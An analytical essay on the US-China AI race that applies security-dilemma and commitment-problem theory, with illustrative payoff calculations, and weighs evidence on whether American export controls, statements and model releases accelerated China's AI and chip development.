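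It is unclear whether Chen's article was aimed at readers in China or abroad. It was published in Chinese in a specialist magazine, which suggests a domestic audience, but it came out less than two weeks before Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington. The law professor Henry Gao told the New York Times that Chen was in effect drawing a red line before talks on AI, according to World Journal (世界新聞網) in *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*. Gao thinks Chen was also telling Chinese technology companies that political security would not give way to an international agreement. Chen may have had both purposes and still believed what he wrote.

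One way to tell belief from propaganda is to check whether Chinese writers tell domestic readers the same thing they tell foreigners. Xiao's centre published its 2026 collection in both English and Chinese, the latter as *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), with the same five chapters. This is weak evidence of sincerity, because anyone can read either edition. The articles in Zeng's sample are better evidence, because their authors were mostly writing for other specialists.

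Admissions that serve no propaganda purpose also suggest that the fear is sincere. Chinese military writers say that China is behind, and Cai says that Chinese models still trail the best American ones and that American pressure might entrench the gap. The timing also suggests sincerity, because anxieties expressed in 2016 were not invented for a summit in 2026.

The best test of whether a state fears something is what it does when acting on that fear is expensive. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul 2026) comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where researchers have examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. These requests show what the armed forces want to buy, which is harder to fake than a speech. They can confirm that China takes military AI seriously, but they are less helpful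 for judging its motive, because a country afraid of attack might order much the same drones and software as one confident enough to attack.

China's decision about chips is more revealing. Di notes that China officially rejected the weakened chips Nvidia had designed for sale there, even though computing power is where the United States is strongest. If the government had only wanted to complain about export controls, it would have accepted the chips and continued to object. The refusal may also have been meant to protect Chinese chipmakers from competition, but it fits Xi's instruction to the Politburo and suggests that his fear of dependence is real.

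## Why a bid for decisive advantage threatens its target

A government can feel threatened by a rival's strength without thinking the rival wicked. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain depended on trade and needed a fleet to keep the shipping lanes open. Its foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. He was right about the danger to Britain, but the fleet that protected British trade could also threaten German trade and colonies, as the Germans knew.

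If the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage in AI, China would be in a far worse position than Germany was. Even if every American official today wanted only safety, a later official could use that advantage to do whatever he or she liked.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Most neighbours are not at war, so the security dilemma must be worse in some conditions than in others. Jervis names two variables that affect how severe it is. The first is whether attack has the advantage over defence, meaning that it is easier to destroy a rival's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. If so, a state must spend more than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces, and whoever strikes first in a crisis does better. The second is whether the tools of defence differ from the tools of attack. Forts cannot be used to invade, so a country that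 builds only forts protects itself without frightening its neighbours. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and the tools of attack and defence look alike.

It is unclear whether AI favours attackers. Claude Mythos Preview can chain software flaws into attacks, but it also helped Firefox's developers repair them, so the advantage may go to whoever gets the model first. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could help attackers invent biological weapons, but also note that it might in some ways make nuclear weapons more likely to survive an attack.

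Beliefs about the balance between offence and defence can do damage even when they are wrong. Bismarck's wars had been quick, with fairly low losses, and most European leaders before 1914 expected the next war to be the same. In Jervis's account, this belief led them to arm heavily and seek allies in advance, and to feel strong pressure to strike first once war seemed likely. The war that followed favoured the defence. An American or Chinese government that wrongly believed AI would make a first strike easy could behave just as dangerously.

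Peace between nuclear powers depends on each being able to destroy the other's cities in retaliation, so a state that can protect its own cities can attack without suffering that retaliation. Jervis therefore counts city defences and very accurate missiles as offensive. Aschenbrenner envisions far better missile defence and sensors that find submarines. Americans might see the missile defence as protective, but for a Chinese planner it would be among the most threatening things the United States could build.

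The second test has a clearer answer. At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it one was looking at. The delegates still managed to agree that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. AI has no obvious equivalent to those weapons, because one general-purpose model can write business software, plan supply routes and look for weaknesses in a power grid.

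Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, adds that outsiders judge such a technology partly by the country that has it, including how far private companies must do what the state wants and how closely civilian and military industry are connected. China has become harder to judge on both counts. Since the 1990s, American policy had been to approve exports for civilian use and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. This required officials to distinguish civilian customers from military ones. As Xi drew more of Chinese society into national security work, officials increasingly found that they couldn't make that distinction, and Washington moved from controls on particular users to restrictions on the whole country, above all the chip controls of October 7, 2022.

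The Commerce Department justified those controls by pointing out that the Chinese military used supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that Washington was not seeking to decouple from China, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said that it did not mean to stifle China's modernisation. But the controls could not separate missile designers from hospitals, so they affected both. Chinese observers found it as hard to tell defensive controls from economic warfare as Americans found it to tell civilian Chinese companies from military suppliers. One semiconductor expert told the New York Times that rules like these would have sounded like an act of war five years earlier.

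Kot studied only how Americans see China, and admits that studying a single case can exaggerate the contrast between a free American market and a Chinese state that directs everything. Chinese officials can ask the same questions about the United States. A Chinese officer has little reason to regard an American AI laboratory as purely civilian when the Pentagon has agreements with leading American technology companies and Anthropic's chief executive has called for the democracies to use AI to achieve military superiority.

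In *The Manhattan Trap*, a critique of the case for racing to superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman (2024) agree that civilian and military AI are nearly impossible to tell apart, but argue that a project to build superintelligence would be a partial exception. It would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and no part of the civilian economy would depend on it until it succeeded. They concede that such a project could become harder to identify if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use much less computing power. A more immediate difficulty is that the companies that talk of building superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding tools, and use much the same models and equipment for both, so a satellite photograph of a huge data centre does not show which purpose it serves.

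Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, concludes that states can safely reveal peaceful motives only when offensive and defensive capabilities can be told apart and neither has the advantage. Offensive and defensive AI capabilities can't be told apart, so a government that wanted to prove its good intentions would probably have to take a real risk.

### How much trust restraint requires

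Jervis explains that states are not constantly at war because they are harder to destroy than people, so they can wait and see what a neighbour does. He cites Adam Smith's reply to a friend who feared that war would ruin England, that there is a great deal of ruin in a nation. The fear of being exploited after holding back drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive such a mistake can extend some trust, but one that could not has to act on the first ambiguous sign. American advocates of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb argued this way, saying that catastrophe was almost certain if the Russians got it first.

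The political scientist Andrew Kydd turned the spiral model into a mathematical game, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) give a simple version in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*. Two states each choose between restraint and aggression, and neither knows whether the other is normal or bad. A bad state always chooses aggression. A normal state is a security seeker, which likes mutual restraint best and would accept it if it could trust the other side to keep to it.

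Invented numbers can show how much trust a security seeker needs before it gives up racing for AI. Suppose it values the four possible outcomes as follows:

- Both restrain themselves: 4.
- It races alone: 3.
- Both race: 2.
- It restrains itself while the rival races: 0.

Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better only if

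*p* > (2 − 0) / ((2 − 0) + (4 − 3)) = 2/3, or about 0.67.

The numerator is the loss the state avoids by racing if its rival is also racing. The second term in the denominator is what the state loses by racing if its rival is peaceful. So this state restrains itself if it is more than 67 percent sure that its rival is peaceful. Two governments on reasonable terms might have that much confidence in each other.

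Now suppose the state comes to believe in lock-in. Losing the race no longer means some bad years followed by recovery, but foreign rule that never ends, and it values this at −20 instead of 0. The threshold rises to 22/23, or 0.96. Other values for a lone loss give these results:

| Value of restraint if the rival races | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| −5 | 88% |
| −20 | 96% |
| −100 | 99% |

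This state is no greedier than before and still prefers mutual restraint to winning. Only its belief about losing has changed, and that belief need not be true. A government that is 90 percent sure of its rival's good intentions, which is high trust between great powers, will now race. Its reasoning is sound, which is why Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model.

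In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, if either state's mistrust is high enough, the only equilibrium is for both to choose aggression. For example, Washington might be certain that China wants peace but also know that China doesn't trust it. Washington would then expect China to race out of fear, so it would race too, and China would take this as proof that it was right to be afraid.

The more vividly Americans arguing for a democratic lead describe permanent rule by whoever wins, therefore, the more trust each side needs before it can hold back. A Chinese reader who believed Aschenbrenner's account of superintelligence would have to be almost certain of American goodwill to favor holding back. As the previous section showed, few Chinese writers show signs of believing it, and for those who don't, the lower threshold may be more accurate. The figures are only illustrative because nobody has measured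 how either government values these outcomes.

Katzke and Futerman use the same kind of game and reach a more hopeful result. They assign a payoff of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to a mutual race and 0 to restraint alone. By the formula above, a state with these payoffs should hold back if it is more than about 11 percent sure that its rival will too. They argue that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous for everyone that even imperfect monitoring would give states enough confidence to stay out of it.

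The paper's numbers make being left behind only slightly worse than a mutual race, which is hard to reconcile with its premise that states regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome. Another example in the paper fits that premise better. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. It regards either as the worst possible outcome, so it goes ahead. Holding back would make sense only if America were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build one.

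The two results differ because the trust a government needs in its rival depends on how losing a race compares with running one. If a government thinks the race itself will probably end in disaster, it gives up little by holding back alone and needs little trust. If it thinks it can survive the race but not defeat, it needs nearly complete trust. Anyone trying to ease the rivalry could therefore make racing look more dangerous or losing look less permanent. Many American advocates of a lead instead make racing look safer and losing look more permanent.

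### Promises from a future hegemon

Better information would help with mistrust. If China could read every American official's mind and found only goodwill, the probability in the formula would rise. But the commitment problem would remain because, as Jervis observes, leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors to the same path, however committed they are today.

James Fearon showed in 1995 how this can lead to war between states that understand each other perfectly, and the political scientist Robert Powell later developed the argument. In another invented example, two equally strong states have to divide something worth 100, and neither can hand over its share in advance. A war would cost each state 10. Each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40 to each, and both would do better to settle for 50.

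Then one of them learns that the other will soon have a decisive advantage, leaving it with only a 10 percent chance of winning a later war. The stronger state could then expect 80 from fighting, which is 90 minus the 10 it would lost in the war, so it would never need to concede more than 20. It may sincerely promise 50 today, but the weaker state knows that it could not enforce more than 20 once the balance has changed. A war now is still worth 40 to the weaker state, so it fights, although both would have preferred the promised peace.

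Aschenbrenner's offer of noninterference, like any offer to be honoured only after China has lost, would require China to surrender its means of enforcing the bargain before receiving what it was promised. China can now answer American pressure with its nuclear weapons and its control of rare earths. Jervis points out that when a state can no longer be hurt, others have little leverage to make it behave well. A decisive American advantage would take away the leverage China has.

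Americans may reasonably reply that elections, courts and a free press would hold a future president to the bargain. These constraints are one reason American allies tolerate so much American power. But Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would also give the few people controlling it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens and make a coup much easier. If they are right, these institutions may be weakest when the president has to keep the bargain.

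Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could itself help countries make binding commitments. That would help only if the means were ready and both sides trusted them before either had pulled decisively ahead.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the American case and ask what a rival who also accepted them would do. The case for a race to superintelligence needs two assumptions. One is that the first country to build it gains a decisive military advantage. This requires the technology to improve military power very suddenly, since other countries could keep up with gradual progress, and to be able to defeat nuclear deterrence. The other is that governments are rational, care most about survival and understand what superintelligence would do, because otherwise China would have no reason to race.

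Under these assumptions, an American project threatens China's survival, so a rational China will respond. It can steal the research and the models, as Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, and keep pace at a fraction of the cost. If American security prevents this theft, China's remaining option is to stop the project by force before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman consider cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, and even small nuclear weapons. China might judge that it could keep such a war limited, or that the risk was still better than permanent insecurity.

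Protecting a superintelligence project against theft encourages an attack, and protecting it against attack encourages theft. Concentrating the project in a few heavily guarded sites makes theft harder, but it also means an attacker has fewer targets to destroy. Loose security makes an attack less necessary because it gives away the lead the project was meant to create.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to escape, and think none of them works:

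- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But in that case it is not racing, and the main reason for an American race disappears.
- America might hide the project. The demands for electricity, chips and scientists would be too large to conceal.
- China might expect to win and therefore see no need to attack. This requires a very close race, in which America has no spare time to make its system safe.

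Mateusz, a colleague of Katzke's at the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that even a country that expects to win might attack to bring its chance of losing as close to zero as possible. By the reasoning of the trust threshold, such a country would still fear a 20 percent chance of permanent defeat.

They also cite Chinese strategists, who write that nuclear stability depends on both sides remaining vulnerable. Superintelligence would end that vulnerability for America alone. In one war game about an AI race, the players who fell behind regularly resorted to military force. The game is weak evidence because its players faced no real losses, but it does suggest that people who fall behind see a reason to use force.

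Katzke and Futerman say that America can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic's plan for a lead of 12 to 24 months relies on chip controls and does not mention a Manhattan Project. However, Anthropic also expects the lead to grow as AI systems help to build their successors, so the distinction might not reassure a worried Chinese reader.

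### Would China really steal, sabotage or attack?

The simplest reply is that Chinese leaders may not believe in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without direct experience of it to dismiss the idea as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely. Di's view that Americans are deceiving themselves is consistent with this. The reply does not refute the trap's logic, which applies only to rivals who accept the American premises. But the trap matters much less in practice if Beijing mostly does not accept them.

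China's disbelief is also a poor basis for long-term policy. American companies and writers are working hard to persuade the world that superintelligence is close, and each striking new model makes their claim more convincing. Rendall and colleagues think that if one country's AI systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly, the other might risk nuclear war to avoid defeat, as the United States did over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. China would then go from indifference to alarm when it had the least time to think.

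A stronger reply is that attacking a nuclear power is a terrible idea. Rendall and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND about preventive attack, find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. The commitment example shows why: if a war today costs the weaker state 60 instead of 10, fighting is worth −10, and even a humiliating peace is better. Only a government that assigned a large negative value to permanent subordination would still prefer to fight.

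An attack might also fail. Engineers can copy a model and move it, companies can rebuild data centres, and most of the people who know how to train the next system would survive. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a strike on the American supply chain might begin there. That would start a war that both countries have tried for decades to avoid. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

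Theft avoids these drawbacks because it is inexpensive, deniable and far below the threshold of war. Both Aschenbrenner and Anthropic say American laboratories are vulnerable to it. If China comes to fear an American breakthrough, more espionage is by far the most likely first response.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In their view, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project, first with spies and hidden cyberattacks and, if these fail, by attacking power stations or data centres. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.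 They reason that no state should attempt such a bid, because every major power can sabotage it and none can expect to succeed.

If the threat of sabotage worked, the Manhattan Trap would become a form of deterrence. But the analogy with nuclear weapons is loose, because nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, while sabotage has to happen before a rival gains dominance. At that stage, a government can only guess at the rival's progress from stolen documents and satellite images. It could easily misread a commercial project and strike too early, or wait too long. The two sides would also need to agree roughly on what counts as a bid for dominance. Chinese officials might draw the line at a 24-month lead that Americans consider modest.

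A threat to destroy cities also stays credible for decades because cities are very hard to protect. Defenders of an AI project can repair software and bury data centres, and better AI might protect the project against cyberattack. The leading country would have strong reason to harden its project quickly, and its rivals would have strong reason to strike before it finished. The forecasters Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their response *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues leave open whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival. Deterrence by sabotage looks too uncertain to rely on until someone can explain how a state would know when to act and whether its sabotage would succeed.

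All of this assumes that a decisive advantage is within reach. Mateusz doubts that America could build such an AI soon, even if it is possible in principle. Great superiority has often not been decisive, as the United States found in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. If America raced for a decisive advantage and found that there wasn't one, it could end up in a standoff like the Cold War, in which both sides have more dangerous weapons and nobody is safer.

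These examples would reassure few people in Beijing. America failed to build the Iraq it wanted, but it removed Saddam Hussein's government within weeks. An American lead in AI could be far too small for world domination and still be enough to bring down the Chinese Communist Party.

### When one side wants more than safety

The security dilemma is a tragedy in which both states act out of fear. The political scientist Randall Schweller objected in 1996 that scholars relied too heavily on this explanation and had forgotten about aggressors. If one state wants to conquer or dominate, the deterrence model applies instead. Shiping Tang, another political scientist, likewise applies the concept only when both sides seek nothing beyond security. Jervis recognizes that reassuring an aggressor can be disastrous. The British thought that misunderstanding had helped to cause the First World War, so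 they treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances, and their policy helped to destroy Europe.

Brown's *An Exploration of the Nascent AI Race Dynamics*, which drew on sources up to about 2019, applied Tang's conditions for a security dilemma to the AI rivalry between the United States and China. Both states must seek security, build up power to get it, and visibly react to each other. The balance between attack and defence also matters. Brown concluded that the rivalry was not yet a security dilemma but might become one if AI gave attackers the advantage. The study came before the chip controls and the American texts about a lasting lead, so its verdict is out of date, but the conditions are still useful.

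Kydd's own results partly support the sceptics. He found that tragic spirals between two security seekers probably account for only a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves, because states learn about each other and those that keep fighting usually have something to fight about. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this result depends on his modelling a single encounter. In a repeated game, one state may misread a move without the other knowing. Their example is Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, which most Americans thought consistent with existing policy and China considered a serious escalation. If neither side knows when the other has misread it, tragic conflict can remain fairly common even when any single misreading is very unlikely. American officials who describe chip controls as narrow military measures, and wonder why Beijing reacts so strongly, may be in this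 position.

In the earlier example, the security seeker, driven by fear, valued mutual restraint at 4 and racing alone at 3. An ambitious state that valued racing alone at 5 would be better off racing no matter what its rival did, and no amount of trust could persuade it to stop. Some American language suggests this kind of ambition. A president who wants "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance seems to prefer it to mutual restraint. Qi says that China also hopes to use new technology to change the status quo, so neither country fits the theory perfectly.

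Most governments are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a state values racing alone at 3.9, so that it only just prefers mutual restraint to dominance, and does not believe in lock-in at all. According to the theory, it will hold back only if it is more than 95 percent sure that its rival will too. The frightened state, which values dominance at 3 but believes defeat would be permanent, needs to be 96 percent sure. Because the two states need almost the same level of trust, an observer in the other capital who saw both of them racing could not tell which was afraid.

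## Whether American moves have made China develop AI faster

Nobody can observe how fast China would have developed AI if Americans had kept quiet and restricted no exports, so any evidence that American moves sped it up is indirect. A Chinese programme that began before an American move can't be a response to it. The case for a response is much stronger if Chinese effort grew soon after the move, went into whatever the Americans had withheld, and was explained by Chinese sources with reference to the move.

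American moves include statements, such as essays and speeches about a lasting lead, and actions, such as export controls. An American company's success can speed up a rival without threatening it, because it proves that something can be done. Competition from Japanese cars made Detroit hurry in the 1980s, for example, but that isn't considered a security dilemma.

Greater effort also does not always bring faster progress, because a government can spend heavily on a technology and still get it later than if it had been able to buy the parts.

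An episode is strong evidence that American moves made China develop AI faster if American words or actions probably made China try harder than it otherwise would have. It is weak evidence if China reacted but something else explains the reaction about as well, and no evidence if China shows no sign of having sped up in response.

### The Third Offset Strategy

Many Chinese strategists saw the Third Offset Strategy of 2014 as an American plan to keep a military advantage over China and Russia, so it is close to a textbook cause of a security dilemma. Chinese officers had been preparing for "informatized" warfare, in which networks link sensors, commanders and weapons. In the years after 2014, they began writing instead about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI does part of the work of all three.

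Most of the evidence linking American moves to China's AI development comes from articles by Chinese writers. In *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, Zeng reports a surge of interest in military AI after 2015 and a consensus that China had to reconsider its own military strategy. He concludes that the US Third Offset and AlphaGo created a sense of insecurity that compelled China to react.

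"Compelled" is probably too strong. AI research made rapid progress in the same years, and Chinese officers were also reading about what Russia, Israel, Japan and several other countries were doing with it. Armed forces that study so many countries would have learned about military AI without Chuck Hagel's initiative. Articles also take little effort to produce, and a jump in their number doesn't establish that the armed forces bought anything sooner. The evidence that American moves made China develop AI faster is therefore weak, although an American bid for military superiority clearly did affect how Chinese officers thought.

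### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

AlphaGo's victories got people across China talking about AI. Some foreign analysts call them China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened America into spending heavily on science. In July 2017, the year after the White House published its two reports on AI, China's State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The drafters wanted AI to support military command, war-gaming and equipment, and they made cooperation between civilian and military developers one of six key tasks. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) also says that China's top leaders began paying close attention to AI in 2017.

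The link to the American reports is unusually clear because the Chinese drafters seem to have borrowed from them. Zeng cites foreign analysts who found considerable similarities, from overall objectives to particular recommendations, and who argued that China was carrying out America's own strategy.

The 2017 plan is good evidence that China was imitating the United States, but weak evidence that American hostility provoked it. AlphaGo was a program for playing a board game, built by a Google-owned laboratory in London, so it was hardly a hostile act by the United States. Zeng also notes that China had various AI initiatives before 2016. The American example probably brought the plan forward and certainly seems to have shaped it, but a government that had simply noticed a promising technology might have done much the same.

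### Export controls and the drive for chips

Chinese leaders have wanted their own chip industry for decades. China's two largest foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, date from the 1990s and 2000, and in 2014 the government set out to lead the world in every major part of the industry by 2030. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described this history in his April 2026 testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, but said that two sets of American measures had put the effort "into high gear" (Chan, 2026).

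The first Trump administration stopped TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, from making chips for Huawei, and kept the Dutch company ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and it tightened those restrictions a year later.

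The controls increased demand for Chinese chips. The Chinese government had long hoped that companies would use domestic chips, but they could buy better ones from Nvidia, which held at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market until 2023. Once Washington banned the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, these companies had few alternatives to domestic ones. By 2025 domestic chips made up nearly 41 percent of the market, about half of them from Huawei. Chan reports that Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026 and that Cambricon, a smaller rival, plans to deliver 500,000. Chinese foundries want to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within a year or two.

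The market share figure partly reflects limits on what Nvidia may sell, and the other figures are targets. The choice of projects is better evidence, because Chinese engineers are working on the equipment that the controls block. SMIC, one of the two big foundries, has begun testing the first Chinese lithography machine of an older but still advanced type. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype EUV machine, though commercial use is probably years away. If China could have ordered the Dutch machine, building another from scratch would have made little commercial sense.

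MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, says the emphasis on AI sovereignty in China's official language is also relatively recent, since earlier official documents still called for international cooperation.

In the best-known reply, Anthropic claims there is little evidence that China's chip programme will challenge American and allied leadership in computing. China's Made in China 2025 industrial strategy and its state chip investment fund both began years before the controls, and China still can't make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, at scale. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei's computing output will fall further behind Nvidia's between 2026 and 2027. It also mentions an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the worry that importing American chips would slow China's own efforts. If that is right, withholding chips may not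 speed up those efforts much either. But the executive wanted the chips, so had a reason to make selling them sound harmless.

Chan thinks the controls slow China in the near term but may speed up its chipmaking in the medium and long term. Chinese companies make up for weaker chips by connecting many of them. This uses a lot of electricity, but China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the technology executive Alvin Graylin also argues that the controls have clearly accelerated Chinese alternatives, although he puts these one to two generations behind the best Western products. He says the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three months while Washington was tightening its controls. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because China might have closed the gap altogether with free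 access to American chips.

Much of this dispute comes from treating two questions as one. Anthropic is forecasting whether the Chinese chip effort will succeed, while Chan is mainly describing how hard China is trying, and China could try twice as hard and still fail. Anthropic's point about dates shows that China was trying before 2022, but not that it would have tried as hard without the American moves. In 2022, after eight years of official ambition in China, Nvidia still had nearly the whole market.

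The controls have probably slowed China's development of AI models. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) says Chinese companies have to choose between improving their models now and preparing for future sanctions. They have become very good at economising. Many of their models use only some of their parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each piece of text, and some store those numbers at lower precision. Chan thinks they do this largely out of necessity. With more chips, the same engineers would probably have made more progress.

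The export controls are strong evidence that the United States provoked China into advancing its chipmaking faster. They are also the clearest case of China trying harder in response to an American action rather than an American success.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, less than two months after the October controls, so it is hard to tell which of the two China was reacting to in 2023.

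Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes two Chinese anxieties, one about losing ground to the United States in technology and strategy, and the other about ideology and the security of the regime. The government regulated generative AI to protect stability at home while promoting Chinese capabilities. Chinese scholars also saw reasons to develop AI faster. In *A Reshaped World?*, scholars at Huaqiao University argue that leadership in AI will affect the distribution of power among states through technical standards, productivity and control over information.

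In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer and Sheehan say they think Chinese AI policy moves in cycles. The balance between control and growth changes with the economy and with how leaders rate China's technology against that of others. They describe Chinese leaders as newly confident after the success of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Those leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings and encouraged local governments to put AI into critical infrastructure faster. Confidence seems to have sped up AI development at least as much as fear did. If fear were the main cause, the strongest push should have come soon after ChatGPT's release, when China felt furthest behind.

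Google also rushed to respond to ChatGPT, though it had no reason to fear foreign domination. Any country with large internet companies would have wanted a chatbot of its own. China clearly sped up its AI development, but the evidence that American moves provoked it is weak.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Chinese security specialists were alarmed, and the minister of state security later included the model in his list of risks. In June, Tang Jie of Z.ai told Elon Musk on X that China would have an equally good model before the year ended, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

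Tang's remark sounds competitive, and Mythos gave him a target, but he was predicting what Chinese companies would achieve. His own company sells models and would have wanted a better one anyway. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and an improved version, GLM-5.3, in August, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Developing a new model takes many months, so at least GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were very likely in development before April. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and fell to ninth by mid-September as American companies released newer models.

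The Chinese government has responded mostly by seeking more control over AI. Reuters reported on July 7 that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, and later that month Xi asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Four ChinaTalk writers estimated what Beijing would do once a Chinese company had a model as capable as Mythos. Three thought that ministries and trusted companies getting the model first, much as Anthropic had chosen its own first users, was at least as likely as any other outcome. The fourth leaned towards the state controlling the model and keeping it secret.

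There is no evidence so far that Mythos made China develop AI faster. A larger government programme would take more than five months to appear, so the conclusion may be different in a year.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 the Chinese government published the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030. The previous plan dates from 2021, so the differences between the two reflect the years in which ChatGPT and the chip controls appeared. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the old one.

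This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any government writing a technology plan in 2026 would have mentioned AI far more often than in 2021. The passages on chips and computing are more useful because they contain measures that correspond to the export controls. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes that the old plan treated semiconductors as part of ordinary modernisation, while the new one is openly about bottlenecks and secure control of critical technology. Chan points to the new plan's call for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls.

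Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks the controls are pushing planners to get more out of the chips China already has. A national network will send work to data centres with spare capacity. Central planners will have more say over where local governments build new ones, since local officials have wasted money on projects nobody needed. Companies will move from their own small server rooms to large shared clouds. In *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, Osaji (2026) sees a more ambitious aim behind the central control of data centres, which is to help China produce cheap models that it can spread abroad. Both may be right, because China would want to stop wasting computing power whether it was short of chips or trying to sell cheap AI.

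The plan is getting financial support. Charles Sun of Yale notes that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent advantage for domestic products when government buyers compare bids. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by as much as half for some data centres with Chinese AI chips. Some large banks aim to increase their lending to innovative companies by about 30 percent.

The plan is strong evidence that American moves have sped up China's work on chips and computing, where planners are preparing to do without American suppliers. It is only weak evidence of this for the rest of China's AI programme, such as robots in factories and AI in public services, because a country with an ageing population and slowing growth has its own reasons to want these.

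### Essays and speeches

There is little evidence that China has done anything because of American essays. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission all made their cases in 2024, and the Trump administration published its Action Plan in July 2025. Chinese planners had time to respond with a crash programme of their own, but in the Five-Year Plan they wrote only a modest line about exploring paths towards general AI.

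Chorzempa sees similarities between the Five-Year Plan and Trump's Action Plan. Both present AI as crucial to strategic competition, and the Chinese drafters use phrases such as "storm heavily fortified positions". But Xi was already talking about winning the initiative in global technological competition in 2018, so he was using this kind of language before Trump's plan. China also released an action plan on global AI governance in the same month as Trump's, and Graylin points out that neither document mentions the other country.

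American writing about a lasting AI lead may still have affected China indirectly, by shaping US policies that China then responded to. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the Biden administration imposed chip controls partly because of the idea that whoever reached AGI first would gain a permanent advantage. The 2022 controls came before all five of the American texts on a lasting lead, so any writing that influenced them must have been earlier. One candidate is the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI, which was chaired by Eric Schmidt and asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

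No evidence shows that the essays and speeches directly led China to develop AI faster. Someone who wants to avoid provoking China should probably worry less about essays like *Situational Awareness* than about what officials do after reading them.

### What China is speeding towards

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wrote in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". If he is right, this suggests that American fears of a race have not so far been self-fulfilling. He has also called the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", because it distorts reality and could make itself true. Transformer quotes this phrase in an article based largely on a paper he co-wrote, so the article and the paper are not independent sources.

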